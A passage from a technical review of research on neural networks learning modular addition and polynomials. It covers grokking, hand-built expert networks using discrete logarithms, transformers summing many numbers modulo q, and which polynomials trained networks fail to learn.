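| Exact phases of Li and colleagues | separate | fourth power | 6,144 |
| ReLU construction of Huang and Li | shared | ReLU | about 760 million |
| Sine network of Huang and Li | shared | sine | 2 |
| Chain of three adders | separate | squaring, with sharpening in between | 1,500 |

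*Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) studies the same trade-off for a wider class of tasks, in which a network must combine a sequence of elements from a finite group in order. A group is a set with an operation that can be undone and whose result doesn't depend on where the brackets go. Addition modulo p is one example. The moves of a Rubik's Cube are another, and their order matters.

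They show that a network with one hidden layer needs a width of order $2^k$ to combine k elements, because it must process them all at once. This width grows more slowly than the number of units in Li and colleagues' construction, but still exponentially. A recurrent network, which processes one element at a time and carries its result forward, needs k steps. A network with several layers can combine neighbouring elements in pairs, so its depth grows only with the logarithm of k. The recurrent and multilayer networks both rely on the fact that (a + b) + c equals a + (b + c).

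Marchetti and colleagues also analysed how a network with one hidden layer learns this task when its initial weights are extremely small. For modular addition, it learns one frequency at a time, starting with those that are strongest in the vectors that encode the numbers. All frequencies are equally strong in a one-hot vector, so that encoding does not favour any of them.

### Adding up to 128 numbers with transformers

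Cryptography provides a practical reason for adding many numbers modulo a large number q. Several new encryption standards rely on the learning with errors problem, in which an attacker sees sums of secretly chosen numbers modulo q with small errors added. A machine-learning attack has to learn such sums.

Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues (2024) trained four-layer transformers to add between 16 and 128 numbers, for moduli from 257 to 974,269 (*Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization*). The largest earlier cases in their overview are six operands and a modulus of 1,000. The six-operand case comes from *Grokking Modular Polynomials*, with an accuracy of 97.1%. That figure is probably for the closed-form solution rather than a trained network, because the network trained in that paper added four numbers.

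The transformers receive each number as a point on the unit circle, at the angle 2πn/q, and predict a point as the answer. With randomly chosen training examples, they failed completely. Saxena and colleagues made two changes. They included examples in which many of the operands are 0, which makes them sums of only a few numbers. They also added a term to the loss, because the networks tended to predict the centre of the circle, which is equally far from every answer. If r is the distance of the predicted point from the centre, the additional term is

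$$10^{-4}\Bigl(r^2+\frac1{r^2}\Bigr)$$

It is smallest on the circle and becomes infinite at the centre.

For 16 numbers modulo 257, the share of predictions within 0.5% of the modulus from the correct answer rose from 1.3% to 99.8%. The 1.3% is close to chance, since three of the 257 possible answers fall within this range. During training, the transformers learned sums with few nonzero operands before sums with more. For 128 numbers, between 92.9% and 96.1% of predictions were within the range, depending on the modulus.

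In these figures, a prediction counts as correct if it is close enough to the answer, which at the largest modulus means off by up to 4,871. A single point on the circle has the same weakness as two sine units, because neighbouring answers are extremely close together. The transformers learned approximately where on the circle a sum lies, which may be enough for an attack, but they did not learn exact modular addition.

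No table-based method comes close to handling 128 operands. With random phases, the cosine formula would need more than 10¹⁰⁰ hidden units for that many. Saxena and colleagues saw no grokking. For 16 numbers modulo 257, their training data covered less than one part in 10³⁰ of all possible inputs, so the networks could not realistically succeed by memorising and improved gradually instead.

*Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus* (2026) measures how often the network's answer is exactly right. Its method also trains the network on the sum modulo Kq, a multiple of the actual modulus q, so that the sum wraps round less often. For 16 random numbers modulo 257, the ordinary sum is about 2,050 on average and wraps round seven or eight times, but modulo 4 × 257 it usually wraps round only once or twice. Reducing the result modulo 257 still gives the right answer. In most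 settings, the method matched or exceeded the exact accuracy of Saxena and colleagues' approach with 100,000 training examples instead of a million.

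## Arbitrary polynomials from combined networks

A polynomial such as 2n₁⁴n₂ + n₁²n₂² + 3n₁n₂³ needs only multiplication and addition, and there are cosine formulas for both. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* therefore combines several small networks, called experts, into a larger one that computes polynomials with S terms:

$$c_1n_1^{a_1}n_2^{b_1}+c_2n_1^{a_2}n_2^{b_2}+\dots+c_Sn_1^{a_S}n_2^{b_S}\ \bmod p$$

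### From operands to answer

Each term has its own multiplication expert, which uses the discrete-log weights to compute $n_1^{a_s}n_2^{b_s}$, the term without its coefficient. The expert receives both operands as one-hot vectors and returns a list $t^{(s)}$ of p scores. The score for the correct product is about 1, and the other scores are noise.

A softmax then sharpens each list:

$$u^{(s)}_i=\frac{e^{\beta t^{(s)}_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta t^{(s)}_j}}$$

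The entries of $u^{(s)}$ are positive and add up to 1. The inverse temperature β controls how strongly the softmax concentrates weight on the highest score. The paper sets β to about 100, which makes $u^{(s)}$ almost one-hot.

Finally, an addition expert with the coefficients built into its input columns takes the S sharpened vectors as its operands and gives the answer.

Take the polynomial above modulo 23, with n₁ = 3 and n₂ = 5. The number 5 is a primitive root modulo 23, and the logarithms of 3 and 5 to this base are 16 and 1. Logarithms add modulo 22:

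| Term | Logarithm of the product | Product | Coefficient | Weighted term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2n₁⁴n₂ | 4 × 16 + 1 = 65, or 21 | 14 | 2 | 5 |
| n₁²n₂² | 2 × 16 + 2 × 1 = 34, or 12 | 18 | 1 | 18 |
| 3n₁n₂³ | 16 + 3 × 1 = 19 | 7 | 3 | 21 |

The three multiplication experts give their highest scores to 14, 18 and 7. In the addition expert's table for the first term, the column at address 14 is the plain addition column for 2 × 14 = 28, which is 5 modulo 23. The addition expert therefore adds 5, 18 and 21 to get 44, which gives the answer 21 modulo 23.

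### Why the softmax is necessary

Without the softmax, each hidden unit of the addition expert receives a mixture of all its input columns. As in a chain of adders, the small errors in the scores add up, and at p = 97 and a width of 500 their combined power is more than three quarters of the signal's.

The addition expert then multiplies these errors together, because it multiplies every entry of the first list by every entry of the second and third and adds each product to the score of the corresponding sum. The cubic activation also amplifies the unwanted terms. By a rough estimate, the noise in the final scores would have a standard deviation of 0.39 instead of 0.11. The largest of 96 such errors is typically about as large as the signal, so the network would get around half of all pairs wrong. Modulo 23, there are fewer noisy entries, and the network would probably get only a few per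 cent of pairs wrong.

The softmax prevents this because the ratio of two products' weights grows exponentially with the difference between their scores. At β = 10, the right product typically gets about 99% of the total weight. At β = 100, a product that scores 0.1 below the top one gets only 1/22,000 of its weight. As long as each multiplication expert scores the right product highest by a clear margin, practically none of its noise reaches the addition expert.

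### Results on six polynomials

The researchers tested three polynomials with two moduli each. The multiplication experts had a width of 500. The addition expert had a width of 2,000 and a cubic activation, since each polynomial has three terms. Accuracy was 100% over all p² pairs in all six cases. The table shows the mean squared error, which averages the squared difference between the scores and the one-hot vector of the right answer:

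| Polynomial | Loss modulo 97 | Loss modulo 23 |
|---|---|---|
| 2n₁⁴n₂ + n₁²n₂² + 3n₁n₂³ | 0.007674 | 0.009758 |
| n₁⁵n₂³ + 4n₁²n₂ + 5n₁²n₂³ | 0.007660 | 0.009757 |
| 7n₁⁴n₂⁴ + 2n₁³n₂² + 4n₁²n₂⁵ | 0.007683 | 0.010201 |
| For comparison: all scores 0 | 0.0103 | 0.0435 |

Modulo 97, a network that always outputs zeros would have a loss only about a third higher than the expert network's. The loss includes the noise in all 96 wrong scores, while accuracy depends only on which score is highest. The network trained on (2n₁ + 3n₂)⁴ modulo 97 had a test loss of 0.00017, about 45 times lower than the expert network's, so training can produce much less noisy scores than the formula does.

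The losses don't quite match the printed weights. With three operands and 2,000 units, the noise variance should be 25.3/2,000 = 0.0127 per score, which is more than any loss in the table. Both columns fit if the code left the factor $2^S/S!$ out of the amplitude. That would make every score three quarters as large, reduce the noise variance to 0.0071, and add 0.25²/p to the loss because the right answer would score 0.75 instead of 1. The total loss would be 0.0078 modulo 97 and 0.0098 modulo 23. Like the misprinted exponent in the addition formula, the omission wouldn't affect accuracy.

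These results prove that suitable weights exist. The designer set them using the exponents and coefficients of a known polynomial and a table of discrete logarithms, so the network learned nothing from examples. The paper states that training a standard network fails on all six polynomials, but it reports training results only for other polynomials.

### How arbitrary the polynomials can be

Both operands appear in every term of the tested polynomials. The multiplication formula requires this because it outputs 0 whenever an operand is 0, even if that operand's exponent is 0. A term with only one operand, such as 5n₁², needs no multiplication expert. The addition expert can receive the one-hot vector for n₁ directly and store the column for 5n₁² at the address n₁. A constant term only shifts the phases of the readout.

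With these additions, the construction covers every polynomial in two operands. For a prime modulus p, this includes every possible table of answers, since exactly one polynomial with exponents up to p − 1 fits each table. But most of these polynomials are very long. At p = 97, the polynomial for a random table has about 9,312 of the 9,409 possible terms.

The width of a single addition expert grows too quickly as terms are added. With four terms, it would need about 13,000 units to keep the noise at the level of the three-term network. A chain of two-operand adders needs only about 1,000 more units for each further term, half for the multiplication and half for the addition.

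### Storing the whole table

A two-layer network with squaring can also store any table exactly, without using its structure. Let $x_i$ be 1 if the first operand is i and 0 otherwise, and let $y_j$ do the same for the second operand. Then

$$\tfrac12\bigl[(x_i+y_j)^2-x_i^2-y_j^2\bigr]=x_iy_j$$

is 1 for the pair (i, j) and 0 for every other pair. One hidden unit can compute each square. There are p² squares of the form $(x_i+y_j)^2$, one for each pair, and p squares each of the forms $x_i^2$ and $y_j^2$, which the pairs can share. The readout adds each product $x_iy_j$ to the score of the answer stored for that pair. The right answer then scores exactly 1 and all others exactly 0, so the network needs

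$$p^2+2p$$

hidden units for any function of two operands. Units that multiply their two inputs instead of squaring the sum need only p², since no correction is necessary. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) uses units of this kind to study modular addition.

| Modulus | Lookup table, any function | Expert network, three terms |
|---|---|---|
| 97 | 9,603 units | 3,500 units |
| 23 | 575 units | 3,500 units |

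The expert network is smaller than the lookup table modulo 97, but has six times as many units as the table modulo 23. At p = 97, the version with a single addition expert is already larger than the lookup table for a polynomial with four terms, while the chain of adders stays smaller for up to ten terms. The existence of weights that compute a polynomial is therefore not remarkable in itself.

The lookup table also shows why the existence of a solution is little evidence that a network will learn it. Setting the table's readout requires knowing the answer for every pair. A network that stores only the training pairs gets all of them right but has no information about the others. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) draws the same contrast for addition, where a table of unrelated entries and the rule a + b can fit the training pairs equally well, but only the rule gives the right answers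 for new pairs.

A trained network can fail on a polynomial because it lacks the capacity or because training doesn't find a solution that exists. The failed networks in *Grokking Modular Polynomials* had 5,000 hidden units. Modulo 23, that is almost nine times as many as the lookup table needs, so weights with perfect accuracy existed and training didn't find them. Modulo 97, the lookup table needs 9,603 units, more than these networks had, but a smaller solution may exist, so we can't tell from the width alone whether they lacked the capacity.

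Training accuracy is another clue, because a network that can't represent a task usually fails on the training pairs too. As Kam and colleagues gradually increased the capacity of their networks, the networks first failed in this way, then memorised the training pairs without generalising, and then grokked. The networks that failed on polynomials at either modulus still got all their training pairs right.

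The training data also contains enough information to identify the polynomial. At p = 97, there are about 10¹⁷ three-term polynomials that contain both operands. Each answer has 97 possible values, so about ten random pairs are normally enough to rule out all but one. The training experiments used about 4,700 pairs. But the ten-pair estimate assumes that the learner knows the polynomial has only three terms and can search through all the candidates, whereas gradient descent adjusts weights without a list of candidates.

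### Training the experts

*Grokking Modular Polynomials* suggests training the multiplication and addition experts separately, then combining them into a mixture-of-experts model. No published study appears to have done this, or to have trained the combined network end to end on a polynomial.

Training the experts separately should be feasible, since networks can learn both operations. But someone would still have to choose the number of terms and the powers each expert computes. The training data would also need the correct product for each term, while a table of the polynomial's values contains only the final sums. Separate training would therefore replace the cosine formulas, but the combined network would not have learned the polynomial from its values alone.

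End-to-end training could use the final answers alone, but the sharp softmax makes this difficult. Gradient descent relies on the derivative of each softmax entry with respect to its score, which is $\beta u_i(1-u_i)$. For β = 100, this is about 1 when all 97 scores are equal, but about 10⁻³³ when one score leads the rest by 0.8. If a multiplication expert scored a wrong product that far above the rest, the final error would therefore produce almost no correction. Starting with a small β and raising it during training might help.

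"Mixture of experts" usually refers to a different design, described in *Sparsity Moves Computation* (Smithline and Mascioli, 2026), in which a trainable part called a router selects one or a few experts for each input. The polynomial network has no router. Its answer is a sum over all terms, so every multiplication expert works on every pair and the addition expert combines all their results.

Smithline and Mascioli trained small transformers with four experts, but their only modular task was addition modulo 113. To test whether a router has to learn a meaningful way to divide work among the experts, they used a separate task, adding 7 to three-digit numbers. The transformers reached 100% accuracy whether the router learned its choices or kept random ones, so joint training needn't produce one expert for each operation. In *On The Specialization of Neural Modules*, a theoretical study of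 linear networks, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024) find that dividing a network into modules doesn't guarantee that each will specialise in a useful part of the task. Wang and E (2025), in *On the Expressive Power of Mixture-of-Experts for Structured Complex Tasks*, prove that deep mixtures of experts can approximate functions with exponentially many separate pieces, but this again shows only that such networks exist.

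The closest experiments reuse only parts of trained networks. Park, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Acceleration of Grokking in Learning Arithmetic Operations via Kolmogorov-Arnold Representation*, exchanged parts between networks for addition and multiplication, as Furuta and colleagues did, and measured the time saved. When trained on 5,000 pairs modulo 97, a network with the frozen middle layers of an addition network grokked multiplication in about 3,900 steps instead of 20,400, and (n₁ + n₂)² in 2,600 instead of 28,500. But they didn't report such a transfer for n₁² + n₁n₂ + n₂², the hardest polynomial in their study, which their transformer learned only when trained on 9,000 of the 9,409 pairs.

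Furuta and colleagues also tried frozen parts on harder polynomials. With the middle layers of a multiplication network, the transformer learned ab + b from 30% of the pairs instead of 50%. They also tested the input tables and middle layers of networks trained on addition, subtraction and multiplication, and none of these six parts let the transformer grok a³ + ab or a³ + ab² + b. Without frozen parts, it could learn a³ + ab from 90% of the pairs. This is weak evidence against combining experts, because each test used a single frozen part for the whole polynomial, while the construction provides a complete expert for each term.

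Training on several polynomials at once worked better. Alone, a² + ab + b² required 80% of the pairs, but 30% were enough when the transformer also learned a² + b² and (a + b)². Furuta and colleagues attribute this to similar representations. There is also a direct algebraic connection, because the hard polynomial is half the sum of the two easy ones:

$$a^2+ab+b^2=\tfrac12\bigl[(a^2+b^2)+(a+b)^2\bigr]$$

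Modulo 97, dividing by 2 means multiplying by 49. A network could therefore solve the hard task by adding the results of the easy ones, although nobody has checked whether it does. Training on (a + b)³ alongside a³ + ab or a³ + ab² + b also raised accuracy on the harder polynomial, but that accuracy levelled off below 100%.

*Learning to grok* (2024) reports that transformers trained on examples of many linear functions ax + by modulo p first learned the functions in their training set and then, if there were enough of these, combined them to solve new ones. The experiments didn't include polynomials with products of the operands.

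Another way to connect simple operations is to write down the intermediate results. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, trained a three-layer transformer on arithmetic expressions modulo 11. At each step, the transformer evaluates one part of the expression and replaces that part with its value. Training it to write out more steps raised its accuracy, eventually above that of a version that wrote fewer steps but used a search procedure. A written number is a single symbol, so the next step gets a clean input, just as the addition expert does after the softmax. However, these transformers could read the expression and learned from its intermediate values, and a table of answers provides neither.

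## Polynomials that trained networks fail to learn

A designer can construct network weights for any polynomial, but training often fails to find such weights. Networks can learn some polynomials from 30% of all input pairs but need 80% or 90% for others, and in three separate studies they failed to learn x³ + xy² + y. The amount of data needed also depends on the network's architecture, the modulus and the other tasks in the training set, so polynomials don't divide neatly into learnable and unlearnable ones.

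### The first list of operations

The failure is as old as the research on grokking. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 parameters (not counting the input and output tables) on twelve operations. Three of them combine permutations of five objects. The other nine use numbers modulo 97:

- x + y, x − y and x/y
- x² + y², x² + xy + y² and x² + xy + y² + x
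- x³ + xy and x³ + xy² + y
- x/y if y is odd and x − y if y is even

Power and colleagues trained on various fractions of each table, with three runs per fraction and up to 100,000 steps per run. On x³ + xy² + y, the transformer memorised the training pairs at every fraction up to 95% but never generalised. At 95%, only about 470 of the 9,409 pairs are left out of training, and each number appears in roughly 180 training pairs. They remark that the data is effectively random to such a model. They give this polynomial as an example, so it may not have been the only failure.

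The transformer did generalise on the last operation in the list, which switches between division and subtraction, so a network can learn a rule that isn't a single formula.

Symmetric operations, in which swapping x and y doesn't change the result, tended to need less data than similar asymmetric ones. For example, x² + xy + y² needed less data than x² + xy + y² + x. Power and colleagues suspected this was partly because a transformer can easily ignore the order of its inputs.

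A simple calculation supports them. Modulo 97,

$$x^2+xy+y^2+x=(x+33)^2+(x+33)(y+32)+(y+32)^2+32$$

so the second polynomial is the first with its rows, columns and answers relabelled. In a two-layer network with separate input tables for the two operands, the two are exactly equally hard to learn. A transformer that uses one table for both operands can't absorb two different shifts in this way.

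Whether a network "never generalised" also depends on how many steps it was trained for. For the product of two permutations, with 25–30% of the data, removing one percentage point of data increased the median time to generalise by 40–50%. At that rate, training with ten points less data would take roughly 30 to 60 times as long. In one longer run on division without weight decay, the transformer needed nearly a million steps to generalise. A network that fails after 100,000 steps could in principle succeed later, although this is less plausible for x³ + xy² + y, which networks failed to learn even with 95% of the data.

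### Two polynomials in a two-layer network

Gromov's two-layer network stayed at chance on the same polynomial even when trained on 90% of the pairs, so the failure isn't limited to transformers.

The network did much better on n² + nm + m². It reached about 97% accuracy when trained on 73% of the pairs, but needed more than 95% of them to reach perfect accuracy. The test loss also stayed well above the training loss, whereas for addition this gap disappears over time. Gromov concluded that the network hadn't learned all the right features, despite its high accuracy.

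The threshold for this polynomial differs between networks. Furuta and colleagues' one-layer transformer needed only 80% of the pairs. The two studies used different architectures and training methods, so it's unclear from these numbers which matters more.

Gromov sorted modular functions into three classes: ones that networks learn easily, ones that take a lot of data and time to learn, and ones that neither his networks nor those of Power and colleagues could learn. He knew of no way to predict which class a new function would fall into.

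### Adding one term to an easy polynomial

*Grokking Modular Polynomials* compares pairs of polynomials that differ by a single term, using two-layer networks with 5,000 hidden units trained on half of all pairs. These are the accuracies on the other half:

| Polynomial | Modulo 97 | Modulo 23 |
|---|---|---|
| (4n₁ + n₂²)³ | 100% | 100% |
| (4n₁ + n₂²)³ + n₁n₂ | 2.27% | 1.89% |
| (2n₁ + 3n₂)⁴ | 100% | 100% |
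| (2n₁ + 3n₂)⁴ − n₁² | 3.93% | 7.17% |
| (5n₁³ + 2n₂⁴)² | 100% | 100% |
| (5n₁³ + 2n₂⁴)² − n₂ | 72.32% | 2.64% |

Random guessing would be right about 1% of the time modulo 97 and 4.3% of the time modulo 23. The test set modulo 23 has only 265 pairs, so accuracies of 1.89% and 7.17% mean 5 and 19 correct answers, while guessing would give about 11 or 12. Both differences are small enough to be luck.

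In five of the six failures, the test loss was higher than that of a network that always outputs zeros. Modulo 97, for example, the network trained on the polynomial with the extra n₁n₂ term had a test loss of 0.0112, compared with 0.0103 for all-zero outputs. These networks gave high scores to wrong answers on unseen pairs.

The exception is the last row, where the network got 72.32% of unseen pairs right modulo 97 but almost none modulo 23. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* doesn't explain the difference, but the cube in the polynomial probably does. Modulo 97, each nonzero cube has three cube roots. The numbers 1, 35 and 61, for instance, all have the cube 1. Since n₁ appears in this polynomial only as n₁³, the rows of the answer table for 1, 35 and 61 are identical, and the same is true for 31 other groups of three. To answer an unseen pair, the network only has to have seen the same n₂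 with one of the two other numbers in the group. With half of the pairs in training, the probability of this is

$$1-\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=75\%$$

The row for n₁ = 0 has no copies, which lowers the expected accuracy to about 74%, close to the measured 72.32%. Modulo 23, different numbers have different cubes, so there are no identical rows to copy from.

The network may therefore have learned which rows are equal without learning the polynomial. The paper doesn't list the unseen pairs that the network got right, but the explanation is easy to check. If it is right, nearly all of the errors should be on pairs for which neither of the two copies was in the training data.

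Repeated values seem to help much less when they involve both operands. The polynomial (2n₁ + 3n₂)⁴ − n₁² has the same value at (n₁, n₂) and (−n₁, −n₂), so copying the value from the second pair could give an accuracy of about 50%, but the network reached only 3.93%. Identical rows are easier to use because the network can learn the same input weights for all three numbers.

The researchers report that changing the hyperparameters made no qualitative difference. However, they publish results for only one training fraction, and experiments by Furuta and colleagues show that training can succeed with a larger fraction after failing with a smaller one.

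### How much data each polynomial needs

Furuta and colleagues trained their one-layer transformer at p = 97 on 30% to 90% of the pairs, in steps of 10 points. They ran each experiment three times for up to 300,000 steps. For sums of powers such as a³ + b³, and for powers of a + b up to the seventh, 30% of the pairs was enough. Other polynomials needed more. The table gives the best accuracy on unseen pairs where the transformer didn't grok:

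| Polynomial | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab + b | 6.1% | 9.7% | groks | groks | groks | groks | groks |
| (a − b)⁴ | 85% | 91% | 91% | 92% | groks | groks | groks |
| a² + ab + b² | 34% | 47% | 56% | 65% | 74% | groks | groks |
| a³ + ab | 4.9% | 9.4% | 11% | 13% | 14% | 16% | groks |
| a² + ab + b² + a | 4.8% | 8.2% | 10% | 13% | 17% | 42% | 67% |
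| a³ + ab² + b | 4.0% | 7.8% | 10% | 12% | 13% | 15% | 18% |

Networks failed to learn the last polynomial here, as they did for Power and colleagues and for Gromov. The 18% accuracy here is still far above chance.

If *Grokking Modular Polynomials* had used this transformer and kept its training fraction of 50%, it would have classified a² + ab + b² and a³ + ab as failures. At 90%, it would have classified both as successes. Accuracy on a³ + ab was only 16% when training on 80% of the pairs, so low accuracy at one fraction doesn't rule out success at a larger one.

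The partial scores for a² + ab + b² closely follow the training fraction, as we would expect from a network that has learned only that swapping a and b doesn't change the answer. For an unseen pair such as (3, 5), it can copy the answer for (5, 3) if that pair was in the training data. This works for about 30% of unseen pairs when 30% of all pairs are in training, and for about 70% when 70% are. The measured accuracies are 4 to 7 points higher, so the transformer had probably learned little else before it grokked. Adding the term a to the polynomial removes this symmetry, and accuracy with 30% of the pairs in training falls from 34% to 4.8%.

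Gromov's 97% is different. Swapping alone would give 73% at his training fraction, so his network must have learned more than that.

Park and colleagues used this symmetry deliberately. They sped up grokking by adding data based on the fact that a and b can be swapped.

The shared input table explains some of the other differences. The polynomial ab + b equals (a + 1)b, which shifts only the first operand, and it needed 50% of the pairs. The polynomial ab + a + b equals (a + 1)(b + 1) − 1, which shifts both operands by the same amount, and 30% was enough.

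Powers of a − b also differ in how much training data they need. The square needed 30% of the pairs, the cube 50% and the fourth power 70%. When trained on 30% of the pairs for the fourth power, the transformer got 85% of unseen pairs right, which is partial generalisation rather than a failure like the one on a³ + ab² + b.

### The modulus

The transformer learned a³ + ab from 90% of the pairs modulo 97 but not modulo 59 or 113. This is surprising because neither the size of the modulus nor the number of training pairs (about 3,100 modulo 59, 8,500 modulo 97 and 11,500 modulo 113) explains it. Gromov expected larger moduli to be easier because the network in his experiments needed a smaller fraction of the pairs when the modulus was larger.

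Cube roots may again be part of the explanation. Some numbers have more than one cube root modulo 97, but none do modulo the other two primes. The term ab prevents identical rows here, but modulo 97 the polynomial still has the same value at the three pairs (a, b), (35a, 61b) and (61a, 35b). With 90% of the pairs in training, 99% of the unseen ones have at least one such counterpart in the training data. Nobody has tested whether the transformer uses these counterparts. The result could also be a coincidence, since Furuta and colleagues tried only three primes.

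A good test would be to train on a³ + ab with more primes of both kinds. Each nonzero cube has three cube roots modulo 61, 67, 73, 79, 97, 103 and 109, but only one modulo 71, 83, 89, 101 and 107.

### Training on several polynomials at once

The other tasks in the training data can matter even more. Networks learned a² + ab + b² from 30% of the pairs when the training data also included a² + b² and (a + b)². The mixed training set had about 8,500 examples, but only about 2,800 were for a² + ab + b², far fewer than the 7,500 needed when it was the only task.

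Mixing a + b with ab + b also helped. Alone, ab + b reached only 6.1% accuracy with 30% of the pairs.

Cubic polynomials benefited less. Adding (a + b)³ to the training data didn't bring a³ + ab or a³ + ab² + b to 100% accuracy.

Mixing operations in training can also make easy ones harder to learn. Transformers needed only 30% of the pairs to grok addition, subtraction or multiplication alone, but one trained on all three together needed more. Its accuracy rose more slowly on multiplication than on the other two, and Furuta and colleagues suggest that the operations compete because they need different Fourier representations.

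The operations in the mixtures that worked are closely related algebraically, but Furuta and colleagues tested too few mixtures to establish a rule. They also didn't include a control in which the easy polynomials were unrelated to the hard one, so we can't separate the effect of related tasks from that of having more training data.

### Reusing trained parts

Furuta and colleagues tested their six frozen parts, the input tables and middle layers of networks for addition, subtraction and multiplication, on 16 polynomials.

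Across the 36 combinations for the six simplest polynomials (2a ± b, 2a ± 3b and ab ± b), frozen parts reduced the necessary training fraction in 20 and increased it or prevented grokking in 14. For example, the transformer learned 2a + b from 30% of the pairs instead of 50% when given the input table of an addition network, but did not learn it at all when given the table of a multiplication network.

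The other ten polynomials contain squares or cubes. Five of them already needed only 30%, the smallest fraction tested, so a frozen part couldn't improve on this. For the other five, a frozen part helped in only 4 of 30 combinations. In one of these, the input table of a multiplication network reduced the fraction for a² + ab + b² from 80% to 70%. All three sets of middle layers prevented the transformer from learning this polynomial. Across all ten polynomials, frozen parts made things worse in 38 of 60 combinations.

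When the middle layers of a subtraction network were frozen and new input and output tables were trained around them, the network failed to learn even subtraction. The same layers could subtract with their original tables, but training didn't find suitable new ones. A frozen part's failure on a polynomial is therefore weak evidence that the polynomial requires a different computation.

Park and colleagues are more positive about reusing trained parts. They report that it helped transformers learn systems of equations and compositions of several arithmetic operations. It also let networks learn an operation when the training data contained only some of the numbers.

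### Attempts since 2025

Most of these results are from 2022 to 2024, and deeper networks and newer optimisers might do better. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have retried the hardest polynomials with them. The new methods have mostly been applied to the easy operations:

| Study | What it varied | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* | optimiser | addition, multiplication |
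| *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* | depth, architecture, activation, regularisation | addition, multiplication |
| Hampton and colleagues | depth, up to 16 layers | addition, subtraction, multiplication |

*Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) introduces an optimiser that makes a two-layer ReLU network grok addition and multiplication after only a few epochs. Networks could already learn both operations, so the improvement is in speed. If a network fails to learn a polynomial even after long training, a faster optimiser would help only if the network needed more training.

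*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) compares transformers with ordinary feedforward networks modulo 97. All ten multiplication runs in this comparison grokked, and the feedforward networks were 1.42 times as fast as the transformers. In *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026) trained transformers with 1 to 12 layers, and with 16, on 30% of the pairs, using the same three primes as Furuta and colleagues. Their set-up would suit a test of a³ + ab with more layers.

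Nguyen leaves polynomials to future work but reports a preliminary success with powers. A two-layer transformer reached 100% accuracy on aᵇ modulo 41, where both the base and exponent vary. He hasn't yet worked out how the model computes this.

*CALT* (2025), a software library for training transformers on computer algebra, covers a different kind of task, where the transformer writes out a complete solution. Transformers did markedly worse on this task modulo 7 than with ordinary whole numbers. Writing out intermediate steps removed much of the difference, so it might also help with modular polynomials.

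In *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether long polynomials of high degree are harder to learn. They randomly shuffled the rows, columns and answers of the addition table modulo 97. The polynomial for one such table has 9,118 of the 9,409 possible terms and a total degree of 190. A network with one hidden ReLU layer and separate input tables still generalised in all 30 runs, with a median accuracy of 100%.

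The control experiments used random tables in which every answer appears exactly once in each row and column, as in an addition table. These tables have practically the same number of terms and the same degree as the shuffled tables. In all 24 experiments, the network memorised its training pairs, but its final accuracy on unseen pairs was below 0.14%, less than the 1% expected from guessing. For an unseen pair, any answer the network has already seen in the same row or column is wrong, so a network that tends to repeat answers does worse than chance.

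The number of terms and the degree are therefore poor predictors of difficulty. The polynomial x³ + xy² + y has three terms and degree 3, but no network has learned it. Networks easily learn a shuffled addition table with more than 9,000 terms.

Gu and colleagues also built tables that are partly regular and partly random, using 64 numbers instead of 97. In one, each number has two digits from 0 to 7. The first digits are added modulo 8, and a random table combines the second digits. Trained on 30% of the pairs, the network had a median accuracy of 23% over six runs, but one run exceeded 99%. When the second digits were also added modulo 8, the median was 94%.

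The size of the random part matters. The random table for two digits has 64 entries, and each occurs 64 times in the full table, so it appears about 19 times in the training data. In another table, only one binary digit follows a rule, and a random table with 1,024 entries, each occurring four times in the full table, determines the rest. The network got the binary digit right for more than 98% of unseen pairs, but its accuracy on complete answers was no better than chance.

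With more training data, the network went from getting parts of answers right to getting nearly all answers completely right. In a table with three regular binary digits and a random part with 64 entries, median accuracy on complete answers was 1.7% when the network trained on 20% of the pairs, 88.2% with 30% and 98.5% with 40%. At 20%, accuracy on complete answers was close to chance, but the network already got one of the binary digits right in 94.8% of unseen pairs.

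## Separability as the dividing line

Gu and colleagues' shuffled addition tables have polynomials with thousands of terms, yet networks learn them, because each is still an addition table with relabelled rows, columns and answers. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* proposes that structure of this kind determines which polynomials networks can learn. Its two hypotheses are about separable functions, which have the form

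$$h\bigl(g_1(n_1)+g_2(n_2)\bigr)\bmod p$$

where $g_1$, $g_2$ and h can be any functions on the numbers modulo p.

### The two hypotheses

The first, called weak generalisation, predicts that two-layer networks trained with common optimisers, loss functions and regularisation will reach 100% accuracy on unseen pairs if the polynomial is separable. The second, strong generalisation, makes the same prediction for standard architectures in general, including transformers and deeper feedforward networks, as long as they have not been pretrained on other data.

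Both hypotheses are "if" claims, not "only if" claims, so neither predicts failure on any polynomial. But the paper presents them as a way to classify polynomials as learnable or non-learnable, which also requires the "only if". Its experiments test both directions, and the networks learned three separable polynomials but not three near-misses. The researchers have no proof of either hypothesis, and they expect one to require a robust classification of modular polynomials and a better understanding of which solutions training favours.

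Gromov had described the same class of functions a year earlier but drew a less sharp line. He called functions outside the class that mix addition and multiplication substantially harder to learn, but called only some of them impossible to learn with the architectures tried by then.

### Which sums to allow

*Grokking Modular Polynomials* counts multiplication as separable, with discrete logarithms as $g_1$ and $g_2$ and powers of g as h. But multiplication doesn't meet the paper's own definition, which uses a sum modulo p. Discrete logarithms add modulo p − 1, and no sum modulo p can reproduce the multiplication table. The definition therefore has to specify the group used for the sum. With sums modulo p − 1, products of nonzero numbers are separable, but the row and column for 0 need separate treatment.

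A somewhat larger group can include 0. The pair $(\log_g n,\,0)$ represents each nonzero number n, and (0, 1) represents 0. The first entries are added modulo p − 1 and the second entries modulo 3, so the second entry of the sum counts how many operands are 0. If the count is 0, h turns the logarithm back into a number, and otherwise it returns 0. This group has 3(p − 1) elements, or 288 for p = 97. Unit 0 in the discrete-log formula also counts zeros, so it serves the same purpose as the second entry.

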